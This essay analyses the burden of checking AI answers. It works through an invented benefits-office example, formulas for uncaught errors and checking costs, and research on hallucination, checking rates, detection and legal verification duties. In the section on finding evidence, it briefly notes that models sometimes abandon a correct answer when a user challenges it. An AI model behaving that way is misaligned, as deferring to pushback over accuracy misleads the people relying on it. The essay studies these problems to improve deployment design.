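# Who Bears the Burden of Verifying AI Answers, and How Deployment Design Shifts It

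## What checking an AI answer involves and who can do it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies, schools and public bodies use these models to answer questions, and some of the answers are wrong. Verification means establishing whether an AI answer is correct by some means other than trusting it. An uncaught error is a wrong answer that a person accepts and then acts on or passes on.

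The burden of verifying an AI answer is the time, money, effort and knowledge that one check requires of the person doing it. Most research on this burden concerns medicine and law, where mistakes have obviously serious consequences. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that researchers have given less attention to the small, routine checks of everyday use and how they add up.

### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

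Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace invented facts in AI answers to the way developers train and test models. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow recurring patterns, so the model rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if the training text lacks a particular one, the likeliest continuation of "was born on" is still a date. For a simplified setting, the researchers prove that the rate of invented facts is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the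 training text. Statisticians use the share of things seen once to estimate how much a sample missed altogether. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a model fresh from pretraining should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives.

Later training removes many of these errors, but most of the usual tests reward guessing because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On one such test, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

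Newer models know more, and the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the most accurate model in December 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of questions, or over half of those it failed to get right. Versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest such share, giving a wrong answer in only about 4% of the cases where they lacked the right one, and a partial answer or none in the rest. The test's questions are hard, and answering them from memory is a different task from looking up an organisation's own documents.

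Checking matters because wrong answers often don't look wrong. Polished prose used to take education and editing, so readers had some reason to treat it as a sign of competence, but a language model can now produce it with almost no effort from the user. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 81 lay readers rated short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When the page had no label or other signal, fabricated texts averaged 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had matched the fabrications to the true texts in length and tone. The exact gap means little because the true text in that condition was about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk and matcha, but the readers plainly had no reliable way to tell them apart.

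Hedged wording was only a weak sign of a wrong answer in *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), which looked for phrases such as "I think" or "might" in the answers of five open-weight models (models anyone can download). No hedge appeared in 75.3% of the wrong answers. If one wrong and one right answer are picked at random, the probability that the wrong one is more doubtfully worded is about 0.56 (counting ties as half), where 0.5 is chance. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have reduced their hedging, but many deployers give the same instruction.

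### The five steps, in a benefits office

Suppose a public benefits office runs a food-assistance programme and has put an AI assistant on its website and its caseworkers' screens. The assistant answers 10,000 questions a month. Three of its users differ considerably in the knowledge and reading skills they can use to check its answers: a caseworker who knows most of the rules, a claimant applying for the first time, and a claimant who reads the office's language poorly.

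The office is invented, but it has real counterparts. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked a British government assistant 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. Its measured accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. At 90%, 1,000 of the benefits office's monthly answers would fall short, though perhaps not disastrously, because the British assessors often marked answers down for covering only part of the question. When the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, asked chatbots about government services, it found that they were generally accurate but had a long tail of significantly wrong answers.

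Now suppose the first-time claimant, who is 45 and has no disability, asks whether she can deduct her bus fares to the hospital. The answer reads: "Yes, travel to medical appointments is deductible. Keep your receipts and enter the costs on your application." Under the rules of California's food-assistance programme that is right for an older or disabled person and wrong for her. To catch the error, somebody has to do five things:

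1. notice that a claim needs checking;
2. isolate the claim;
3. find evidence;
4. compare the claim with the evidence;
5. decide what to do with the answer.

Fact-checking researchers usually divide the work into three stages. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, call them detection, verification and determination. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides automated fact-checking into claim extraction, evidence retrieval and verdict. Five steps are more useful for judging a design, because a person can be good at one step and unable to do the next.

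Noticing that an answer needs checking takes attention and a reason for suspicion. The claimant has neither, because the answer is short, clear and welcome. A caseworker might pause, knowing that deductions tend to come with conditions. Nobody can pause over everything, and automatic systems face the same limit. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) explains that these systems first filter for claims worth checking because retrieving and weighing evidence at scale takes a lot of resources.

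Isolating the claim to check can be hard. The bus-fare answer contains at least three claims (the deduction exists, receipts are necessary, the costs go on the application), but the error lies in a condition it never states. Checking an argument includes recovering its unstated assumptions, as Ma observes of scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026). Here the assumption arose from the question, because the claimant never gave her age. Sadi and colleagues tested a similar situation by deleting the name of the subject from each question. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in a third of cases. They answered the rest, and only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing context or the assumption made. Long answers also make the claim that matters harder to find among the many that don't.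 Shortening them can reduce accuracy, as happened when the Open Data Institute's researchers forced chatbots to be concise.

Finding evidence requires knowing that the office has a policy manual, where it is, and which words to search for in the manual's language. Many people ask the assistant again instead. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on spotting errors mentioned checking. Of those, 70% described going to another source, such as a textbook or lecture slides, and 30% described returning to the same model to repeat the question or ask for its source or confidence. Returning to the model is weak verification. A different second answer is a warning, but a matching one may repeat the same mistake, and models sometimes change a correct answer when challenged. Asking for a source counts as verification once the user opens and reads that source.

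Comparing means reading the rule and checking whether the person's facts meet its conditions. The effort this takes depends heavily on what comes with the answer. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of research for Microsoft, use the example of a maze. If the AI answers only that a way through exists, the user must solve the maze to check it, whereas a drawn path takes moments to follow. The effort also depends on how deep the check goes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models early checking as a search for obvious errors and deeper checking as redoing the computation, cross-checking against outside sources or calling an expert. One of its example curves for the effort of checking is *s* + *s*²/2, where *s* is the depth of the check from 0 to 1. Its slope rises from 1 to 2, so the last small increase in depth takes twice as much effort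 as the first. The curve is an assumption, but its shape matches the common experience of phoning a government department to settle a detail.

The last step in checking an AI answer is deciding whether to accept it. Even trained people sometimes accept wrong answers (overreliance) or reject right ones (underreliance). Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles difficult questions about food assistance, some with chatbot suggestions and some without. On the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds. On the hardest, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct scored only 65%, compared with 22% for those working alone. The researchers had asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so the results apply to people who must decide without finding evidence or comparing the answer with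 it, as happens fairly often in a busy office.

Many answers also should not simply be accepted or rejected. The bus-fare answer is true for someone else, so the sensible decision is to correct it.

Two measures follow from these steps. The checking rate is the share of answers that somebody checks, and is best reported separately for wrong and right answers. An office that knows only that users check a fifth of all answers does not know how many of the wrong ones they check. The detection rate is the share of checked wrong answers in which the check finds the error. A claimant who looks up the deduction, stops reading at the heading "Medical travel" and misses the error raises the checking rate but lowers the detection rate. Together with the number of wrong answers, the two rates determine how many errors get through.

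### Who can take the steps

The developer is the company that builds the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model in front of users and decides how its answers appear. For GOV.UK Chat, Anthropic is the developer and the Government Digital Service is the deployer. Legal texts do not always separate the two. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" both for whoever develops a system and for whoever places it on the market. The user is the person who asks. A recipient is someone who did not ask the AI but receives work or information based on its answer, such as a man the caseworker advises by phone after consulting the assistant.

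Each of them has a different part of what is needed to check an answer. The developer can make the model err less often or decline to answer more often, but can't see this office's manual or its claimants. The office has the manual and people who can read it, and it can have the assistant ask for a claimant's age before answering. The claimant knows her age and her bus fares but may not know that the manual exists. The caseworker has some of both kinds of knowledge and can stop a wrong answer before it reaches a client, which is why Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers. The man on the phone has the least to work with, because he hears a conclusion without its wording or source and may not know that an AI was involved.

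A wrong answer can also harm people other than these four, who never see it and so have no chance to check it. If the caseworker wrongly tells the man that he does not qualify, he may not apply, and his children would then eat less well.

### Doing the check, paying for it, answering for it

Who does the check, who pays for it, and who answers for an error it missed are separate questions, though people often confuse them. University teaching illustrates the difference. *Verified, not generated* (2026), on AI-written study materials, favours having a named tutor check the material before release over leaving the job to students. It adds that the university should count the hours in the tutor's workload, because otherwise teachers on insecure contracts end up doing the checking unpaid. The tutor does the check in either case, but the university pays for it only if the hours are counted.

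In the benefits office, a line under each answer that reads "please double-check" leaves the claimant to spend her own time checking it. If 200 claimants a month ask about medical travel, that means 200 separate checks or, more likely, a handful, because most claimants won't do one. Ma argues that every reader who verifies a claim in a scientific paper repeats work that the author could have spared them by setting out the support once. Similarly, one member of staff could check the office's standard answer on medical travel once for all 200 claimants. That check would cover only the part of the answer that is the same for everyone, and someone would still need to check each claimant's facts to see whether the rule fits her case.

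Responsibility for errors is separate from the work of checking. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even an AI system that could verify its own output perfectly would establish only whether the output is correct, not who is accountable for it, because high-stakes work needs a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Whether such a person is necessary is debatable, because an organisation can accept liability for answers that nobody in it has read. Either way, the office could leave every check to claimants and still compensate them for errors, or check everything itself and disclaim liability as far as the law and its contracts allow.

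### What the main designs do to the steps

A risk label shows how likely an answer, or part of one, is to be wrong, and is meant to make noticing easier. A source check automatically compares the claims in an answer with documents that should support them, and is meant to make isolating, finding and comparing easier. Interface friction is a delay or required step before a user can see or accept an answer. It is meant to make the user think, so that noticing becomes compulsory.

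*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, found that reviewers had to read all of a tool's output when it gave no confidence signal, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to read to 49%, though errors then exceeded the set tolerance in 3 of 20 configurations. Labels and source checks also introduce errors, and a claimant who doesn't check an answer because it has no warning label is relying on the labeling to catch any mistakes.

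An office can also take over some of the steps by having staff review answers before claimants see them. The steps take about as much work as before, but the people doing them are paid and have the manual in front of them.

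## Estimating how many errors get through and what checking costs

To choose between a risk label, a source check and a staff review, the benefits office needs a rough idea of how many errors would get through under each, and how many hours people would spend checking. A short formula gives the errors:

uncaught errors = answers × error rate × (1 − checking rate on wrong answers × detection rate)

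The last two rates multiply because people catch an error only if they check the answer and then spot the error. If they check half of the wrong answers and spot the error in half of those, they catch a quarter of them.

### A month at the benefits office

Suppose 5% of the assistant's 10,000 monthly answers are wrong in a way that could mislead someone. Suppose users check 30% of both right and wrong answers, and that checking a wrong answer reveals the error 70% of the time.

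That makes 500 wrong answers. Users check 150 of them and catch 105, so 395 get through. At four minutes each, the 3,000 checks take 200 hours, which is more than one full-time job. The office never sees this time if claimants do the checking at home. Users spend 190 of those hours checking answers that were right, and the checking averages 114 minutes per error caught.

Suppose a better model cuts the error rate to 2%. Because users see fewer mistakes, they check 10% of answers instead of 30%. Of the 200 wrong answers in every 10,000, they check 20 and catch 14, so 186 get through. If they had kept checking 30%, 158 would have gotten through.

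The users may be right to check less. With the new model, uncaught errors still fall by more than half, and checking takes 67 hours instead of 200. Compared with checking at the old rate, users save 133 hours and let 28 more errors through, or nearly five hours saved per extra error. That is a fair trade if an error means a claimant spends an afternoon on the phone, but a bad one if it means she loses a month's food assistance.

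A smaller improvement in the model could leave the office worse off. If the error rate falls only to 4% and users stop checking altogether, 400 errors get through, compared with 395 before. Users had been catching 21% of the errors, so a new model must make over 21% fewer errors to ensure that fewer get through even if users stop checking.

| Case | Wrong answers | Checking rate on wrong answers | Detection rate | Uncaught errors | Hours of checking |
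|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 30% | 70% | 395 | 200 |
| Better model, same checking | 200 | 30% | 70% | 158 | 200 |
| Better model, less checking | 200 | 10% | 70% | 186 | 67 |
| Slightly better model, no checking | 400 | 0% | – | 400 | 0 |
| Old model, same number of checks, better aimed | 500 | 60% | 70% | 290 | 200 |

In the last case, users still make 3,000 checks but direct more of them at wrong answers, checking 60% of the wrong answers and about 28% of the right ones. This prevents 105 more errors without taking more time. Users of an ordinary chat window probably can't target their checks this way unaided. In an experiment on how people verify AI answers, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference between people's checking of right and wrong answers when the interface gave no sign of uncertainty.

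The formula also assumes that people act on the errors they spot, and it leaves out correct answers that people reject because of a check. Both omissions can matter. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI models' ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

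With those figures, the office's users would catch 66 of the 150 wrong answers they check and wrongly doubt 285 of the 2,850 right ones. A claimant with the policy manual open may do better than an expert judging a video. But when most answers are right, even a low false-alarm rate means many false alarms, and some claimants would give up benefits they were owed.

### When a check is worth the user's time

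The checking rate is the result of many small decisions. A user who weighs costs and benefits will check when

perceived chance of error × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of the check

If a claimant can check an answer in four minutes, would spot an error 70% of the time, and thinks 5% of answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would make her lose more than 114 minutes, or something she values as much. The threshold rises to 286 minutes if she thinks 2% are wrong, and to 19 hours if she thinks 0.5% are. In that last case, she will sensibly check almost nothing except answers about large sums.

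A user decides whether to check an answer by how likely she thinks it is to be wrong, and a fluent answer gives her few clues about that. Her decision also depends on her own ability. If she doubts she would understand the relevant rule once she found it, looking for it takes just as long but is worth much less to her.

The loss in the rule is also only the loss to the person deciding whether to check. A caseworker who passes on a wrong answer to a caller may never hear about it, even though the caller loses his benefits. Her reasons for checking are then her conscience, her professional standards and the risk of a complaint. A deployment can therefore have too little checking even if every user is rational.

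This account of checking comes from research on explanations. Many researchers expected people to catch more errors when an AI explained its answers, but experiments repeatedly failed to show this. One interpretation was that overreliance is a bias built into human thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued instead that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and that in most of the earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

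Five studies with 731 people tested the idea. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, because following the explanation was then much less work than solving the maze. Easier explanations and higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance further. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

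A path through a maze is easier to check than an answer about benefits, because anyone can see whether the path goes through a wall, while a claimant comparing the answer with a benefits manual can't be as certain. Still, some people describe using the rule in ordinary life. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about invented facts in AI answers. About 11% of those who used AI said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One wrote that they trusted the answer fully "if it's ok to be wrong" and only "70-80%" if it had to be correct. The questions were open-ended, so more people may do this without mentioning it.

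The rule treats checking as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long to keep checking. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is one, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time needed to find an error. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and if it is missed, somebody loses *c* minutes later.

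Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as its expected benefit, *q* × (*c* − *R*) × e^(−*V*/*k*) / *k*, is more than one minute. A careful worker stops when the two are equal. At that point, the chance that an error remains, *q* × e^(−*V*/*k*), equals *k*/(*c* − *R*). This doesn't depend on *q*, so the same share of checked answers still contain errors whether the model is good or bad.

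In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, or 600 to deal with later if nobody finds it. The share of answers with an uncaught error is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. At the benefits office, a careful user would spend 8.9 minutes on each answer at a 5% error rate and 4.3 minutes at 2%, and about 85 errors a month would get through at either rate. A better model therefore saves time but lets the same number of errors through, until its error rate drops below 0.85%. Below that rate, checking is not worth the time, and further improvements to the model reduce uncaught errors. Making errors quicker to find reduces uncaught errors straight away.

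The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve. With other curves, the share of errors that get through changes as the model improves. The result also requires a worker who knows the error rate and treats the later consequences of errors as her own. The office's users meet neither condition, which is one reason to expect closer to 395 errors than 85.

In this model, trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes after counting the time someone spends dealing with the extra errors. (This holds when the true error rate is above about 8.5%.) Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only seven minutes.

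Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers, which checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When their instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when given the true rate, and the share of briefs in which a wrong figure got through rose from zero to 22.5%. AI reviewers with explicit costs in their instructions may behave quite differently from people, so the test mainly shows that the model's logic can work in practice.

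### What happens when errors are rare

The worked example assumed that users check less as the model improves. The decision rule implies this, but there is little direct evidence from chatbot users. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. Finding an invented citation may make people more careful, in which case they would check less if the model invented fewer. But students who check more also find more invented citations, and a one-time survey can't separate the two explanations.

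In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 49% said that invented facts had left their trust unchanged, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) warn that how people check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler. They also point out that checking only what looks suspicious misses the errors that are hard to spot.

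The detection rate can also fall when errors are rare, and the evidence for this is much stronger, though it comes from a different task. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other researchers have replicated the effect many times.

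Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped mammograms into the normal workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, after which about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancer was common. None of those working in the practice reported noticing an added case.

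The percentages from X-ray scanning don't apply directly to checking a benefits answer against a manual, because the tasks differ. But people checking answers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, since both tasks involve looking repeatedly for a fault that usually isn't there. If so, detection rates from experiments are too high for everyday use, because experimenters plant a lot of errors to get enough data. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared tools for judging AI answers, 30% of the answers were wrong. In *EduPanel*, planted errors made up about a quarter of the ratings that experts reviewed.

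A drop in vigilance matters more when more answers are checked. Suppose the detection rate falls from 70% to 55% when only 2% of answers are wrong. Among 10,000 answers, uncaught errors rise from 186 to 189 if users check a tenth of them, but from 60 to 90 if staff check them all. An office that moves the checking to its own staff therefore has more reason to worry about vigilance than one that leaves it to claimants.

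### Error rates for the formula

An office could take its error rate from a published test, but results vary a lot with what the test requires. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or editing a string of letters. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When all four variants had to be answered correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all, the average fell to 86%.

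The formula should use the single-try figure, because each claimant usually asks once. The stricter figure matters to an office that tests the bus-fare question, sees a correct answer and assumes that 200 claimants will get the same one. The claimants will word the question differently, and the model writes a new answer each time. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. In most of the groups where a leading model failed, it failed just one of the four variants.

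The errors, however, tended to cluster on particular questions. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes independently, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time, well below the 86% the researchers measured. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. An office can deal with these errors more easily, because staff who find one can correct it for everyone who asks in the same way.

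Neither figure is an error rate for a benefits office, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and the models had no search tools or documents to consult. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text, but between 64% and 89% on questions with images. An office that lets claimants upload photographs of their payslips should therefore estimate a separate error rate for the photographs.

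A model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads *AA-Omniscience* on factual recall, came ninth in *Humanity's First Exam*. Error rates also don't fall on every task as models improve. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT and found no consistent decline in invented or misrepresented legal citations.

So the office has to measure its own error rate by having someone who knows the rules mark a random sample of real answers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of answers are wrong, it needs about 150 marked answers without an error (the rule of thumb is three divided by the rate). An assistant whose true error rate is just under 2% would almost always fail that test, so in practice the sample has to be larger. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85%, it takes 352 drafts in a row without an error to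 show that a model is good enough to leave unchecked.

Users also need to know more than the number of errors. In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) divides the risk into how often a tool fails, how severe the failure is and how likely someone is to catch it. These correspond to the three quantities on the left of the decision rule. Studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools fail, but Williams finds no body of evidence that covers all three. Without that evidence, a lawyer can only check everything or accept a risk of unknown size.

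### How often people check

Published checking rates differ even more than error rates, mostly because researchers count different things. Three sources show the range.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the AI gave.

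The formula uses the share of answers that get checked, but the 94.7% is a share of people. The survey result is consistent with a checking rate of about 2%, if each of those people checks one answer in fifty, or nearly 50%, if each checks every other answer. The survey also relies on people's own reports of a habit that most of them probably think they should have.

Other surveys give figures that seem to conflict with this one. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in the same month, and about 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI answers said they did so at least some of the time. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. All three figures could be accurate, since the same person might check a medical answer but paste an unread summary into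 an email.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) avoided the problem of self-report by recording how 12 undergraduates used the references in answers from nine chat systems. Participants' hover and click rates on references were below 25% for every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%.

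Participants were told to judge whether each answer was accurate, so people without that instruction might click even less. But the participants had nothing at stake, and a claimant worried about her rent may well click more. Twelve students are also too few for a reliable average. A student who already knew why leaves change colour (one of the questions) could check that answer without moving the mouse, and a click doesn't show that anyone read the page or compared it with the answer.

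In the largest source, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, taken from real conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to have collected. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 28.7% of those replies as asking for support or confirmation, or disputing the answer.

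That is close to the 30% in the worked example, but it measures something else. A user who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though she is only asking the same model again. A user who looks the rule up on the office's website and then carries on chatting counts as accepting the answer, because the records don't include source clicks or visits to other pages. Someone who reads the answer and leaves isn't counted. The researchers also didn't establish which answers were wrong, so their data can't show how often users check wrong answers.

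The same records suggest why so few people follow up sources. Nearly 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, while 1.33% included a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the detector for appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time in a small audit, and the exported records had lost some links that users saw on screen. Even allowing for both problems, answers that appealed to an authority usually had no link to open.

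Questioning also varied a lot between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed over 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing. A person whose code won't run learns of an error without looking for it, but a claimant given a wrong answer about bus fares may not find out for months. An office should therefore not base its checking rate on that of programmers.

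None of the three sources gives a checking rate that the office can use in the formula. Until the office has measured its own, it would do better to use a range, say 5% to 30%. With a 5% error rate and 70% detection, 483 errors go uncaught at the lower checking rate and 395 at the higher. These figures are close because even the higher rate leaves most errors uncaught. The office can therefore estimate its uncaught errors fairly well without knowing much about its users' checking habits, provided it knows its error rate.

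### When the duty to check cancels the time saved

Unlike a claimant, who may decide that a check isn't worth her time, a lawyer often has to check, because courts and professional rules require her to stand by everything she files. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that this duty often makes the net value of AI to lawyers negligible, because every gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand. In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts.

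An assistant's net value is the time it saves in producing the work minus the time spent verifying its answers. It saves nothing when asking, checking and repairing together take as long as doing the work by hand. Suppose a caseworker needs 20 minutes to look up a deduction and write to a client. With the assistant, she spends one minute asking the question and four comparing the answer with the rule it cites, so she saves 15. If she also has to make sure that no other rule changes the answer, she instead spends 18 minutes reading the whole chapter and saves one minute, which a single correction would use up.

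The two cases differ in the kind of error the lawyer is looking for. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the AI left out. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking up the citation, but she can find an omitted decision only by redoing the research, because nothing in the text points to it. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for legal research, where a thorough check amounts to doing the task again, and weaker for a summary of a document the lawyer has already read.

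His reason for expecting verification to grow along with efficiency is less convincing. He argues that as lawyers trust AI more, mistakes harm clients more and checking becomes more important. That may be true, but a check can become more important without taking longer. Reading a cited judgment takes the same time however quickly the draft was written.

Under a strict duty to verify, the check doesn't get shorter as the model improves. A user who follows the decision rule checks less when errors become rare, but a lawyer who must verify everything still has to read the same judgments. A better model saves her only the time she would have spent on repairs. If a repair takes ten minutes and she catches every error, cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% saves her an average of 18 seconds per task.

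Lijo notes that however good the model is, the work takes at least as long as asking, waiting and checking. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. If an expert reviews every output, the review time alone limits the speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times. When experts also redo the work that fails review, the speedup is between 1.12 and 1.39 times, according to the GDPval paper. Checking every output therefore greatly reduces the gain but doesn't always eliminate it.

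Practising lawyers disagree about whether AI saves them time once checking is counted. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal site, objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers' tasks take. It argues that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a mediocre draft is quicker than starting from a blank page. A lawyer replying in the comments says that checking AI research is a different job, because it can take a long search to conclude that a case doesn't exist. Both may be right about the work they have in mind, but the critic has no timings either.

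Estimates of the time AI saves should also count the errors left in the work. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. The second analyst seems to have saved 28 minutes more, but whoever finds the wrong figures will have to deal with them.

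To compare such cases, Lijo divides the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. In the benefits office, the assistant would save the caseworker time, but much of the time spent dealing with errors would be the claimant's, so counting only staff time will make the assistant look better than it is.

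As Williams explains, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 lets the amount of review depend on the tool and the task, and allows less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. A firm that had tested a tool on its own kind of work could then save more time as the tool improved. Few firms could do this today, because they would need error rates for particular legal tasks. Under New York's guidance, legal aid programmes should track these rates themselves, although they have less money and staff for it than almost anyone else in the legal system.

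## How expertise and time change the cost of a check

The result of the decision rule depends on who is checking, because a check that takes an expert two minutes can take a beginner twenty. Suppose the caseworker and the first-time claimant at the benefits office read the same AI answer. Both think it has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost €100. The caseworker needs two minutes to check it and would spot an error 90% of the time. The claimant needs 20 minutes and would spot an error 30% of the time. Each person's time is worth €15 an hour, or €0.25 a minute.

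| | Caseworker | First-time claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the check | 5% × 90% × €100 = €4.50 | 5% × 30% × €100 = €1.50 |
| Cost of the check | 2 × €0.25 = €0.50 | 20 × €0.25 = €5.00 |
| Checking time per error caught | 44 minutes | 22 hours |
| Chance of error after a check that finds nothing | 0.5% | 3.6% |

The caseworker should check the answer rather than the claimant, even though the claimant would lose the €100. Checking would be worthwhile for the claimant only if she thought the chance of error was above 17%, or if she stood to lose more than €333. She would also learn little from a check that found no error, since it would lower the chance of error only from 5% to 3.6%.

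The example makes the generous assumption that the caseworker cares about the whole €100. If a mistake only means an awkward phone call for her, which she would pay €10 to avoid, her check is worth €0.45 to her but costs €0.50, so neither of them checks.

A claimant who would go hungry without €100 has more at stake than the sum itself, so she has reason to check smaller amounts. But the 20-minute figure is for a claimant who reads the manual's language easily. The 90% figure is for a caseworker with the manual open, and the Los Angeles caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, who had to answer without looking anything up, did much worse.

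### Where a beginner's check fails

*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) is an observational study of 16 academics, 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers, who used chatbots for research they had already planned. Each worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, without knowing that the study was about checking. The sample is too small for percentages, but the study shows what knowledge contributes at each of the five steps.

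Participants often noticed a problem because an answer conflicted with something they already knew. Two of them, for example, went back to the source when a chatbot seemed to credit a claim to the wrong place. People lack that prior knowledge when a topic is unfamiliar. One participant said of a term she didn't know, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful." She and another participant stressed that taking answers at face value is riskier on an unfamiliar topic.

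Knowledge also helped participants pick out the claims that mattered. Six noticed inaccuracies and chose not to correct them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model, decided it made no difference, and focused instead on where the paper's data came from. A claimant can't tell which errors matter, so she has to check everything or choose claims at random.

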